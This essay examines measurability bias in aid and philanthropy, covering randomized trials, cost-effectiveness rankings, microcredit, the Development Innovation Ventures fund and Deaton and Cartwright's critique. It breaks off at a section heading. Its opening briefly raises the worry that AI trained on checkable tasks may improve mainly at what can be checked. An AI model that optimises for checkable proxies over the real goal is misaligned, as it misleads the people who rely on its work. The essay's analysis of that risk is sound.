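# Measurability bias in aid and philanthropy, and what it predicts for AI trained on checkable outcomes

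## How aid and charity came to rely on trials and rankings

Measurability bias means giving activities with easily measured results more resources than the better evidence for them justifies. From about 2000, some aid agencies and philanthropists began to choose projects using randomized trials, cost-effectiveness rankings and numerical targets, and critics soon accused them of this bias. The best-known critics are the economists Angus Deaton and Lant Pritchett, and Andrew Natsios, who ran the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) from 2001 to 2006. They argue, on different grounds, that money and talented people have gone to easily counted things like bed nets and school attendance at the expense of economic growth and competent government, which are harder to count. Defenders reply that aid before the trials relied largely on guesswork, and that many of the guesses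 were wrong.

The same worry now arises about artificial intelligence. Developers train many AI systems on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test, and the systems may improve more at these tasks than at work that nobody can readily check. The aid sector has about twenty-five years of experience with a similar pull toward what can be measured.

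### What a randomized trial measures

A charity that wants to know whether more textbooks help children learn cannot find out just by comparing schools that have many books with schools that have few. Wealthier families buy more books, and their children would probably get better grades anyway, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Research to help the world's poor* (2019) explains. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers avoid this problem by assigning people or places to a programme at random and comparing them with others who do not get it. Rich and poor schools then tend to fall evenly into both groups, though chance does not guarantee this in any single trial. An RCT is one kind of impact evaluation, a study that estimates what a programme changed compared with what would have happened without it.

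*Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) reported a trial in 134 villages of Rajasthan. Thirty villages had a reliable monthly vaccination camp. Another 30 had the same camp, and parents there also received raw lentils for bringing a child and metal plates once the child had completed the course. The remaining 74 villages got nothing new. About eighteen months later, the researchers surveyed households to see how many children aged one to three were fully vaccinated.

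| Villages | Fully immunised | Difference from villages without a camp |
|---|---|---|
| No camp (74) | 6% | |
| Monthly camp (30) | 18% | 12 points |
| Monthly camp with lentils (30) | 39% | 33 points |

The last column shows the average treatment effect, the mean difference a programme makes across the people in a trial. For every hundred children, the camp with lentils produced about 33 more full immunisations than no camp. The average does not show who gained. As Deaton (2019) points out in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, it can be positive even if most people gain nothing or even lose.

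The table also doesn't show whether lentils would work in Nigeria, or in Rajasthan if a government department ran the camps. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a result found in one place and group holds in another. Scale can matter too, since a programme that helps a few villages may push up prices or crowd other people out when a government extends it to a whole country.

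Trials also made economists more careful to distinguish outputs, which are what a programme delivers, from outcomes, which are what changes as a result. In the mid-1990s Michael Kremer and colleagues began a series of experiments in schools in western Kenya. Some schools got extra textbooks and others got free meals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that neither of these outputs made any difference to the outcome, learning, and that if the textbooks helped anyone, it was only the very best pupils.

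### From one trial to a ranking

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares programmes by how much of one chosen outcome each produces per dollar. A later paper, *The incremental cost of improving immunization coverage in India*, gives the average cost of a fully immunised child in the Rajasthan trial as $56 at camps without lentils and $28 at camps that gave them away. The lentils lowered the cost per child because they brought in about twice as many children, and much of a camp's cost is fixed.

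Programmes in different countries can also be compared if they share an outcome. Dhaliwal, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Comparative Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Inform Policy in Developing Countries*, compared eleven programmes from six countries by the extra time in school each produced per dollar. They included only programmes tested in randomized trials. Telling families in Madagascar and boys in the Dominican Republic how much schooling raises earnings ranked near the top, along with giving out deworming pills in Kenyan schools. Mexico's cash payments to families whose children attended school produced much less extra time in school per dollar.

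The Mexican programme also gave cash to poor households, a benefit that a ratio of school years to dollars leaves out. Cost-benefit analysis would count it, because it compares programmes with different aims by converting all their effects into money. It can also show whether a hospital is worth building, whereas cost-effectiveness analysis only ranks options. But someone has to decide how much money a year of life or a gain in test scores is worth, and Dhaliwal and colleagues prefer cost-effectiveness analysis largely because there are few agreed prices for such things. They accept that their method can help an education minister who wants more children in class but can't help a prime minister choose between education and health, which is the kind of choice that much of the critics' case concerns.

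Health economists have a partial solution in the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness, with illness weighted by severity. This measure lets them compare treatments for quite different diseases without assigning a monetary value to health.

Even when the outcome is the same, cost-effectiveness figures depend on accounting methods. *The Decisions Behind the Numbers*, a guide from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes two hypothetical teams that study similar programmes and arrive at $400 and $1,200 per outcome. The guide attributes the gap in many such cases to the teams' methods. J-PAL's *Infinitely cost-effective?* discusses a ranking of 27 education programmes by learning gained per $100, and treats such a ranking as a starting point that may not be enough to settle a decision.

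### From project appraisal to the Nobel prize

Aid agencies calculated the returns on their projects long before anyone tested aid with randomized trials. In Deaton's history, the World Bank started with ports, roads and power plants and found that commercial profit was a poor guide to whether a project improved people's lives, because tariffs, rationing and exchange controls distorted prices in many borrowing countries. In the early 1970s, two groups of economists therefore developed methods for calculating shadow prices, which are meant to reflect what a good is worth to the economy. Ian Little and James Mirrlees wrote one version for the OECD, and two authors turned it into a manual for the Bank in 1975. The calculations were complicated, and the Bank's lending officers had reasons to lend quickly.

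The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (2010) found that the share of projects with an estimated rate of return fell from 70 percent in 1970 to 25 percent in 2008. Staff told the evaluators that cost-benefit analysis usually came after the decision to go ahead, which created pressure for the results to support that decision. A little over half of the decline came from growth in sectors where the Bank seldom does such analysis. Over nearly forty years, the Bank's portfolio shifted towards work whose benefits its staff found hard to price or did not try to price, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money always moves towards what can be measured.

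Meanwhile the Bank had shifted its focus from individual projects to whole economies. It saw little point in appraising one road if prices were wrong throughout an economy, so governments had to fix the distortions and the macroeconomy first. This led to structural adjustment, in which the Bank lent on condition of economic reform. Deaton thinks the Bank was "half right". Better macroeconomic management helped growth and poverty reduction over time, but economists learned more about what slows growth than about what speeds it up.

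Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo argued in *Poor Economics* that we know what we are doing only at a small scale, so knowledge has to accumulate trial by trial. In 2003 they and Sendhil Mullainathan founded the Poverty Action Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It became the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, or J-PAL, in 2005. J-PAL's *About us* page reports more than 2,200 randomized evaluations by its researchers.

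Private donors got their counterpart, GiveWell, in 2007. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends in the finance industry wanted to know where to donate and asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused. Two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began evaluating charities full time. They hoped that guiding even a small portion of donors well would push charities to compete on how much they helped people. In its early years GiveWell looked for interventions that were "proven cost-effective" (Karnofsky 2012, *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*). According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, GiveWell's list of top charities in June 2025 began with seasonal malaria medicine, insecticide-treated bed nets and vitamin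 A supplements.

In October 2019 Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer won the Nobel prize in economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited the new research with stopping waste as well as finding successes, because governments and organisations had closed many programmes that did badly in reliable evaluations. *Randomized Control Trials in the Field of Development* (Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud, 2020), a volume of mostly sceptical essays, acknowledged that trials were a real advance. But it warned that their status as a "gold standard" crowded out other methods and ruled out projects that could not meet the demands of randomization. The editors say the most eminent advocates of trials declined to contribute.

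USAID, the largest American aid agency, stopped delivering aid on 1 July 2025. In the 2024 fiscal year it had managed more than $35 billion and worked in about 130 countries (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Agency for International Development*, 2025). President Donald Trump ordered a pause in foreign assistance on 20 January 2025, pending a review, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programmes. The agency still exists in law, and the State Department runs what remains. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Wood and Hill (2026) argue in *One battle after another* that this will not automatically bring the agency back.

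The cuts were very uneven. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *U.S. Foreign Assistance*, report that tuberculosis and malaria appear to be the only sectors where USAID's new commitments rose in fiscal 2025, while those for good governance, civil society, agriculture and water supply fell by more than two-thirds. This pattern fits the critics' argument about measurability, and the Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026) credits outcome data with helping to protect the American HIV programme. But the pattern is only weak evidence for that argument, because support for Ukraine was also cut only slightly, which hardly reflects good measurement, and the president's order had made consistency with foreign policy an explicit test.

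### Three practices under one name

Complaints about measurement in aid often fail to distinguish between trials, rankings and output indicators. A trial is research that estimates what one programme did, and nobody is obliged to act on the result. A ranking of charities or health programmes is a guide to spending, and may be based on trials, weaker studies or extensive modelling. Output indicators are a management tool. Headquarters uses them to track how many nets a country office handed out or how many teachers it trained, without a comparison group.

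Trials and performance targets can work against each other. An agency in Kenya with a target for textbooks delivered could have met it every year and reported success, but it took a trial to find that pupils were learning no more than before. So a defence of trials may be sound and still not help an official who spends the week filling in indicator tables. The critics also object to different things. Deaton's main objection is to what people infer from trials, and Natsios's is to the auditors and budget offices that demand numbers from an agency. Pritchett objects to the attention that small, testable projects get when, in his view, growth and capable states do far more for the poor.

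### What the charge of measurability bias claims

Under the definition at the start, favouring a measurable programme is a bias only when the preference goes *beyond what its better evidence justifies*. Suppose a funder has $1 million and wants to prevent as many deaths as possible. Good trials suggest that programme A will prevent 200. Programme B, which would reform a health ministry, has no trial behind it. The funder's best estimate is that B has a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1,000 deaths and will otherwise prevent none, which averages out to 100. The funder should choose A, and that choice isn't biased even though the money goes to the measurable programme. If B's chance of success were one in two, it would prevent 500 deaths on average, and a funder who still chose A because B's results would never show up in a report would be biased. Much of the argument about aid is over what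 the estimate should be for programmes like B.

The charge therefore breaks into three claims:

1. Resources follow measurability. Activities with easily measured results get more money, staff and attention.
2. They do so more than the evidence warrants.
3. The result is less good done than the same resources could have achieved.

Budgets and staffing records can test the first claim. Testing the second requires a standard for how heavily to discount weak evidence, and reasonable funders disagree about that. The third is the hardest to test because it depends on what the neglected work would have achieved, which nobody measured. It could also be false even if the other two are true. Deaton, who calls the role of trials in reducing poverty rates "largely a matter of faith", grants that the tools for influencing economic growth are limited. If donors can do little about growth, the poor may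 have lost very little when donors withheld money from it.

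## The case for trials and cost-effectiveness rankings

Defenders of trials usually argue that somebody will spend the money anyway, so it helps to know which way of spending it achieves most. A ministry will run schools and a donor will hand out mosquito nets whether or not anyone understands economic growth. According to *Use it or produce it* (Edwards 2026), Dean Karlan, who founded IPA and was USAID's chief economist from November 2022 to February 2025, thinks asking "Does aid work?" is about as informative as asking "Does medicine work?" Doctors can test a particular drug on a particular condition, and economists can test a particular aid programme in much the same way.

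The argument works only if programmes with the same aim differ widely in what they achieve per dollar and experienced people are bad at telling which ones achieve more. It also matters that the people who run a programme have little reason to publicise its failure. If all this is true, a fairly cheap test can do more for the poor than a lot of extra effort on an average programme.

### Why defenders distrust expert judgement

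There is decent evidence that programmes differ in cost-effectiveness, including Dhaliwal and colleagues' ranking of education programmes. Costs can vary a lot even within one organisation. *What does a CARE dollar actually buy?* (Mountain, 2026) reports on the charity CARE's analysis of more than 500 of its own projects, and finds that the cost per person is about two-thirds lower in projects that reach more than 10,000 people. That figure covers only what CARE spent, not what people gained. Rankings can also exaggerate the differences between programmes, since a programme may come top partly because chance inflated its trial result.

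In the 2000s many economists reasonably but wrongly thought charities should charge a little for bed nets, because people might not value or use something they got for free. Pascaline Dupas had helped start a charity that gave nets away, and when it was criticized for this she decided to test the claim, as Ogden (2020) recounts in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*. She and Jessica Cohen randomly varied the price of nets at antenatal clinics in Kenya. Raising it from zero to 60 US cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points, and women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than women who had paid.

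Standard theory predicts that fewer people will buy at a higher price, but not how many fewer, and here that number settled the question. The World Bank had long advocated fees for health services. In an interview reprinted in *Michael Kremer's Approach To Economics* (Ogden, 2026), Kremer points to a later World Development Report in which the Bank accepted that fees can deter people more than a rational model would predict. GiveWell relied partly on the Kenyan trial when it directed $100 million to free nets. Ogden, who chaired GiveWell when he wrote about this, admits that there is no randomized evidence that the trial changed anyone's mind.

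### Six trials of microcredit

Microcredit means very small loans, usually to poor people without collateral and often to groups of women who guarantee each other's repayments. Its supporters hoped borrowers would start businesses and escape poverty. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006 for their work on microcredit. Lenders could point to millions of loans and high repayment rates, but neither figure shows whether borrowers became less poor. Comparing borrowers with neighbours who didn't borrow doesn't show this either, because the borrowers may have been more ambitious to begin with.

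In January 2015 the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published six randomized trials of microcredit together. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Rachel Glennerster and Cynthia Kinnan ran the Indian trial, and Karlan co-wrote the paper on the Mexican one. In most of the six, researchers randomly chose the places where a lender would expand, then surveyed households both there and in the places left out, so the surveys included people who never borrowed. In the Bosnian trial, researchers randomized among individual applicants instead.

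| Country | How the researchers made the comparison | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| India | A lender opened in 52 of 104 Hyderabad neighbourhoods | Existing businesses made more profit, but household consumption did not rise significantly |
| Mexico | The country's largest microlender expanded into some areas and not others, charging about 110% a year | No sign of a transformative effect on 37 outcomes |
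| Morocco | A lender entered some villages and stayed out of similar ones | Likely borrowers earned more from their own businesses and less from casual labour, with no overall gain in income |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | A lender made offers to some of the applicants it would have narrowly rejected | More self-employment, but no evidence of higher household income |
| Mongolia | Villages got group loans for women, individual loans or neither | Group loans raised food consumption and women's enterprise, but not income |
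| Ethiopia | Lenders expanded into some rural areas and not others | Much more borrowing, with no detectable effect on most outcomes |

In their introduction to the six papers, Banerjee, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman described the effects as "modestly positive, but not transformative". The Center for Global Development's *Six newly published RCTs show limited impacts on poverty* states the main result in its title. Some households built up a business, but they often gave up other work to do it. The trials also found little evidence that microcredit was ruining its customers, as some people had thought.

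These averages can hide gains made by a few people. In Hyderabad the new lender raised the share of households with a microcredit loan by only 8.4 percentage points. If each additional borrower had gained $100 and nobody else had gained anything, the neighbourhood average would have risen by about $8, which a survey could easily miss. So the trials are better at ruling out a transformation of whole communities than at ruling out a useful gain for a few people. But enthusiasts had promised transformation, and six teams working with different lenders on four continents all failed to find it. Ogden cites a later analysis by Rachael Meager that pooled microcredit trials and found that their results varied less from place to place than they had seemed to.

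The lenders would probably not have published this themselves. Banerjee and Duflo recount in *Poor Economics* that when the first results came out, large microfinance organisations responded with stories about successful borrowers. The episode also complicates the charge of measurability bias, because microcredit already had impressive output indicators but lacked a comparison group. The trials showed that the programme was less effective than those indicators had suggested.

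The same method also produced evidence in favour of a programme. In 2015 Banerjee, Duflo, Karlan and others published trials from six countries of the "graduation" approach, which the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC had developed for extremely poor families. Each family gets an asset such as livestock, along with training, coaching and some temporary income support. Families were still consuming more a year after the help ended. J-PAL's *When do innovation and evidence change lives?* describes how BRAC and others used these findings to raise money, and counts more than 2.5 million people reached by direct scale-ups and adaptations. Both approaches aim to get poor people into small businesses and both sound plausible, so it's not obvious how a donor in 2005 could have known which to prefer.

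### The return on Development Innovation Ventures

Most tested ideas fail or stay small, so critics can fairly ask whether funding and testing them pays for itself overall. Kremer, Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas tried to answer this for Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund that USAID started in 2010. DIV accepted proposals from anyone in any sector. It made small grants for pilots, larger ones for testing, and the largest only to expand projects that had good evidence. USAID's *DIV* (2022) reports 252 grants in its first decade.

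The study covers the 41 innovations that DIV funded between 2010 and 2012. Nobody had good data on what most of them achieved, so the economists calculated a lower bound on benefits per dollar. They estimated the benefits of a few successes, counted all the others as zero, and divided by the cost of the entire portfolio. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine innovations had reached more than a million people, and that the economists used the five of these with high-quality data on their impact. Those five were water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers, digital monitoring of attendance, affordable glasses, and stickers urging Kenyan minibus passengers to complain about dangerous driving.

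For each innovation, the economists multiplied the number of people reached by the net benefit per person, then credited DIV in proportion to its share of the investment in developing the innovation. Kremer (2023) shows the calculation for the glasses in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*. A trial had found that tea pickers with glasses for age-related blurred vision were 22 percent more productive. The economists assumed half that gain, 11 percent, for the 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries. DIV had put in $430,000, or 5 percent of the investment, so its share of the net benefits came to $31.8 million. The same calculation for the stickers credited DIV with $2.6 million in net benefits on a grant of $207,000.

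The five innovations produced $281 million in net benefits through 2019, at least 17 times the $16 million cost of the whole portfolio, including administration. Duflo and Kremer (2023) estimate a social rate of return above 143 percent a year, compared with the fund's initial target of 15 percent. The glasses and stickers together account for only about $34 million, so nearly nine-tenths of the measured benefit came from the other three innovations. Kremer compares this pattern to venture capital and argues that people should judge such a fund by its whole portfolio rather than by how many projects succeed.

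The estimate includes some generous steps as well as cautious ones. A trial among tea pickers is weak evidence for the effect of glasses in 43 countries, even after halving the effect. Splitting the credit according to investment stops two funders from claiming the same benefit, but Kremer notes that it doesn't show what would have happened without DIV. If other donors would have paid for the dispensers, DIV's true contribution was smaller. The figure is a lower bound only if the other 36 innovations did no net harm. Kremer also disclosed an interest in the result, since he was DIV's scientific director and had helped to develop some of the innovations.

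Still, the fund would have returned more than it cost even if the benefits were a tenth of the estimate. The ratio can't show, though, that DIV was a better use of money than, say, advice on tax reform. The early portfolio included voter report cards and election monitoring in Afghanistan, and all such work counts as zero in the calculation because nobody could put a reliable dollar figure on it. This is harmless when deciding whether the fund was worth having, but a donor would be making a serious mistake by ranking DIV's projects on their measured returns to decide what the fund should support next.

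DIV's former leaders now run it as an independent charity, the DIV Fund. Its fundraising page, *Let's shape the future of global development*, gives an estimate of $39 in social impact per dollar but, unlike the source of the earlier figure, doesn't show the calculations needed to assess it.

### Trials inside large public systems

Trials can also test large government programs, not just small charity projects. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government on an experiment across 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people. The government was introducing payment cards that required a fingerprint check before people could collect pensions or wages from a public employment scheme. It agreed to choose at random which subdistricts would get the cards first.

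The rollout was patchy, but workers in the subdistricts with cards got their wages faster and more predictably, and less of the money was stolen before it reached them. The time workers saved was worth as much as the system cost, even without counting the reduced theft. Ogden puts the estimated savings at $38.5 million a year.

This case suggests that trials can deal with more than small things like nets and textbooks. Paying people what the law entitles them to is a basic test of state capability, meaning the ability of public organizations to do what they set out to do, and the trial showed one way to improve those payments. But the state could already run a huge employment scheme and organize a new payment system, so the trial is weaker evidence about how a government becomes able to do such things.

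Karlan's examples include Indonesia, where the government replaced deliveries of subsidised rice with electronic vouchers for almost 19 million households. Edwards notes that the change drew on research that Australia had funded from 2012. Karlan argues that helping governments spend their own budgets better can achieve more than improving aid projects, because government budgets are larger than aid budgets. He points to research units inside Rwanda's education ministry, Peru's environmental regulator and Nigeria's central bank.

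Successes on this scale are rare. Bédécarrats and colleagues calculated that fewer than 5 percent of J-PAL's impact evaluations had led to a larger programme or policy. Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer (2016) nonetheless argue that small academic projects have sometimes reached very large numbers of people, and that researchers need not choose between interesting questions and important ones. As with DIV, the size of the few successes matters more than the success rate. But this defence requires adding up the benefits and costs, as Kremer and his co-authors did for 41 DIV grants, and nobody has done that for all of J-PAL's trials.

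### What an agency will accept, and how much evidence to buy

*The Why and How of Foreign Aid* (Karlan, 2026) draws on Karlan's time at USAID, where his office moved some spending towards programmes with better evidence. He proposes using cost-benefit analysis to choose which problems and countries to spend on, then cost-effectiveness analysis to get the most per dollar on the chosen problem. A cost-effective programme can still be a poor use of money if it solves a less important problem.

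According to Edwards's summary of the argument, Karlan found that staff were much more willing to accept cost-effectiveness analysis than cost-benefit analysis. Under cost-benefit analysis, a health or education team has to justify its favourite programme and may lose its budget to someone else. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the team's goal as given and helps the team achieve more. By the time USAID published its position paper *Cost-Effectiveness* (2024), during Karlan's years there, the agency had revised its main operational policy to give cost-effectiveness more weight in planning and assessing programmes.

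That is good practical advice, but it also helps the critics' case. An agency that asks only the comfortable question will keep improving its programmes without finding out whether it is working on the right problems. Edwards suggests this may be why agencies refine programmes rather than move money between them. If so, the bureaucracy is partly to blame for the narrowness that critics see in rankings, because it turned down the tool that could have compared health with roads.

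Karlan thinks it is a mistake to set evaluation budgets as a percentage of a programme's cost, as agencies often do. He would spend more on evidence when it could influence a lot of future spending and when people know little about the answer, and less when the decision has already been made for political reasons. Suppose a government is considering spending $200 million on a tutoring programme that has a one-in-four chance of doing nothing. A trial that would reliably detect this could save up to $50 million on average, so it is well worth paying $2 million for, even if the pilot itself costs only $1 million. If the president has already promised the programme and will go ahead regardless, the same trial has no value for this decision.

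Applied consistently, the rule wouldn't favour whatever is easiest to measure. It would direct evaluation money to institutional reform, which receives some of the largest and least understood spending, if a study had a reasonable chance of producing an answer. That condition matters because a reform of an entire ministry may leave nothing to compare it with.

Karlan complains that donors spend far too little on evidence. According to Edwards, he cites a World Bank estimate that spending less than 1 percent of a project's cost on research design and data can raise the project's impact by more than half. Edwards also cites a Center for Global Development estimate that nine major donors spent less than 0.6 percent of their disbursements on generating rigorous evidence between 2010 and 2025.

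### How the movement changed, and what it still denies

Ogden sorts the criticisms of trials into seven groups, from weak statistics to ethics, and argues that researchers have since changed their practice in ways that answer many of them. Critics said that a trial shows whether something worked but not why, and researchers began designing trials to separate possible explanations. They also began registering their plans publicly, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. When critics called the topics trivial, economists ran experiments on tax collection, factory jobs in Ethiopia and policing in Colombia. Researchers responded to the problem of external validity in part by running the same test in several countries.

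Ogden says it is impossible to know whether the critics caused these changes, and he chose his examples to illustrate the point, not systematically. Pritchett, one of the critics, had begun giving a talk in which he declared that he had won the debate, and Ogden agrees that the criticisms were generally valid. He even describes the movement's progress with Pritchett's own model of reform, in which people start from a problem they have noticed themselves and adjust as they learn. Kremer had similarly argued in his Nobel lecture, *Experimentation, Innovation, and Economics* (2019), that experiments put economists in contact with practical problems and let them try again quickly. He later gave the example of a telephone advice service for farmers, which raised the share of users who reached the content from 52 to 63 percent by repeatedly testing different versions.

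By October 2026 the World Bank had named Kremer its chief economist. Ogden finds this ironic, because the early experimenters saw themselves as upstarts challenging the Bank's focus on macroeconomics, and one of them is taking the post just as industrial and energy policy become top priorities again. Meanwhile, many of the organisations that produced and used trial evidence have closed or lost their funding.

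The defenders accept that trials attract attention, and many of them wanted money to move towards tested programmes. They mainly dispute that resources have followed measurement further than the evidence justifies, and that the poor have lost by it. They also dispute how far research has shifted. Ogden quotes a count by the economist David McKenzie, who found that only 44 of 454 papers in development journals in 2015 were randomized trials. This is a fair answer to the claim that trials have taken over the field, but it doesn't show where aid budgets went.

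Defenders of trials justify their preference for tested programs with cases like microcredit and bed nets, where people who were confident without trial evidence turned out to be wrong. These cases support discounting untested claims heavily, but they don't establish how large the discount should be for a reform that no trial could test.

Ogden argues that the poor have lost little, because the neglected alternatives wouldn't have achieved much. Governments rarely take academic advice on trade or public debt, and he sees no reason to think that one more average development economist on these topics would make any difference. The same economist could help an agency run a programme better. Ogden offers no measurements to support this, and his argument concerns the average economist, whereas Pritchett worries that the movement has absorbed some of the most gifted ones.

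## Deaton and Cartwright on what a trial can show

A funder who marks down untested programmes needs to know how much a trial establishes about the tested ones. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think that the public, and sometimes researchers, overestimate this. They argue that a single trial's result can be far from the truth about the people in it, and that even a correct result shows little by itself about anyone else. They don't oppose trials or try to rank methods.

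### Why an unbiased estimate can be far from the truth

Deaton and Cartwright start with a simple model in which each person's outcome is the sum of what the programme does for that person and what everything else does, such as family income or a good teacher. Subtracting the control group's average outcome from the treated group's then gives:

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = β̄₁ + (S̄₁ − S̄₀)

The left side is the difference in mean outcomes between the treated group (1) and the control group (0). β̄₁ is the average treatment effect among the people treated, which is what the researcher wants to know. S̄₁ and S̄₀ are the average combined effects of all other causes in each group, so the bracket is the part of the difference due to those causes.

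If a researcher could repeat the random assignment endlessly with the same people, the head starts would average out to zero, which is why statisticians call the estimate unbiased. But the researcher assigns people only once, and randomization doesn't limit how large the head start is that time.

Suppose four pupils would score 40, 50, 60 and 90 without tutoring, and tutoring would add 5 points to each score. A researcher picks one of the six possible pairs at random to tutor.

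| Scores the tutored pair would get anyway | Head start | Estimated effect of tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | −30 | −25 |
| 40 and 60 | −20 | −15 |
| 50 and 60 | −10 | −5 |
| 40 and 90 | +10 | +15 |
| 50 and 90 | +20 | +25 |
| 60 and 90 | +30 | +35 |

The six estimates average 5, which is the true effect, so the method is unbiased. But every estimate is off by at least 10 points, and half of them make tutoring look harmful.

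With 400 pupils, such large imbalances would be much rarer. The researcher could also calculate a standard error to gauge how much the estimate would vary from one random assignment to another. Deaton and Cartwright see this as the real merit of randomization, and credit the insight to the statistician Ronald Fisher. They object to stronger claims, such as the statement in a World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank manual that the estimate "constitutes the true impact of the program" because randomization has eliminated every other explanation.

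Background knowledge can make a trial more precise. A researcher who knew last year's scores could pair the two weakest pupils with each other, and the two strongest, then tutor one randomly chosen pupil from each pair. This would rule out the two worst estimates in the table, −25 and +35. But the researcher has to know that past scores matter, and enthusiasts often praise trials for not needing such knowledge.

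### When a few people gain a great deal

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. Deaton and Cartwright show that the standard test can go wrong when a programme has very large effects on a few people. Microcredit may be such a programme, if most borrowers gain little and a few talented ones build real businesses.

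Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials of a programme with an average effect of zero, in which most people lost a little and a few gained a lot. For each of five sample sizes, they drew 100 samples from this population and randomized each sample 1,000 times. A sound test would wrongly find an effect in 5 percent of these trials.

| People in each group | Trials that wrongly found an effect |
|---|---|
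| 25 | 13.5% |
| 50 | 11.2% |
| 100 | 8.7% |
| 200 | 7.1% |
| 500 | 6.1% |

One of their samples of 100 people shows how this happens. One person gained 48.3 from the programme and the other 99 lost about 0.5 on average, so the overall average was close to zero. When chance put that person in the treated group, the estimate was roughly +0.5, but that single outcome made the results vary so much that the estimate was rarely statistically significant. When that person was in the control group and never got the programme, the treated people appeared to lose about 0.5 each. Their results varied little, so the estimate was much more likely to be significant.

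Most of the false alarms in this simulation, then, are findings of harm. If microcredit works this way, the flaw would make it look worse than it is. Researchers can't fix this by dropping the outliers, since a few people's large gains may determine whether the programme was worth its cost. The distortion is small with 500 people in each group, but a population with rarer and larger gains would need a bigger trial.

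### What a cause needs in order to work

Deaton and Cartwright argue that a programme's average effect depends on how common its "support factors" are, meaning the other conditions it needs in order to work. Leaving a television on, for example, can burn a house down only if the wiring is faulty and something nearby can catch fire. Suppose tutoring adds 10 points for children who have eaten breakfast and nothing for hungry children. The average effect is then 8 points in a district where 80 percent eat breakfast and 2 points in one where 20 percent do. Even a perfect trial in the first district would give the wrong estimate for the second, however many times it was repeated.

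For this reason they dislike the usual description of external validity as something a result either has or lacks. A result that fails elsewhere can still be useful if someone works out why. They also criticise the method behind J-PAL's cost-effectiveness rankings. In their manual, Dhaliwal and colleagues explain carefully how to adjust a programme's costs for local prices, exchange rates and population density, but pay little attention to whether its effects will change too.

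Expanding a programme can reverse its effect. Cocoa farmers who learn to use fertilizer better in a trial harvest more and earn more, but if every cocoa farmer does the same, the price falls. If harvests rose by 20 percent and the price fell by 30 percent, farmers' revenue would fall by 16 percent.

### The same contract from a charity and a government

The best-known test of whether a result holds when a different organisation runs the programme comes from Kenya. Earlier trials run by charities had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost much less than civil servants, and a school could dismiss a bad one. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) covered 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers randomly chose 64 schools to get a contract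 teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya and 64 to get one through the education ministry, on the same terms. The other 64 got no contract teacher. The programme began in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in English and mathematics in October 2011.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.18 would move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

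| Comparison | Charity | Government | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for schools' average scores before the programme | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change in each school's scores over time | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

The adjustment matters because the government's schools happened to start about 0.1 standard deviations ahead of the charity's. This is the chance head start in Deaton and Cartwright's equation, and here it was large enough to hide most of the difference. Bold and colleagues found no sign of tampering with the random draw. They prefer the adjusted figures, with good reason, but the conclusion depends on that choice. The gap of 0.16 is significant only at the 10 percent level, while the gap of 0.20 is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

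Salaries arrived three months late on average in the government's schools and two months late in the charity's. Politics probably mattered more. During the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government gave all 18,000 permanent jobs. The deal didn't cover teachers in the trial, but any who expected a permanent job had less reason to fear losing their temporary one. Of those hired through the government, 38 percent believed that the union represented them, compared with 15 percent of those hired through the charity.

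The gap in test scores was roughly half as large where the government's teachers had no observed contact with the union or the 18,000 new hires. This is a correlation in a small sample, so it doesn't prove that the dispute caused the failure. But it fits the idea that the contracts worked only if teachers believed their jobs could end, and that the national expansion weakened this belief.

The ministry could get good results under some conditions. Scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations in schools where it hired teachers centrally, paid them more and trained parents' committees to supervise them, although only four schools had this combination. The national programme did not include the committee training.

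Defenders of trials can fairly cite this study in their favour, since Bold and colleagues found the problem by randomizing who ran the programme. But most trials don't randomize that. Deaton and Cartwright cite a wider analysis by the economist Eva Vivalt, who found that trials run by governments typically report smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. They also point out that a trial needs willing partners, cooperative participants and competent data collectors, and worry that these needs have too much influence on where trials take place. If so, programmes may work unusually well in the settings where they are easiest to measure, and a funder who takes the results at face value will expect too much.

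### The case against a hierarchy of evidence

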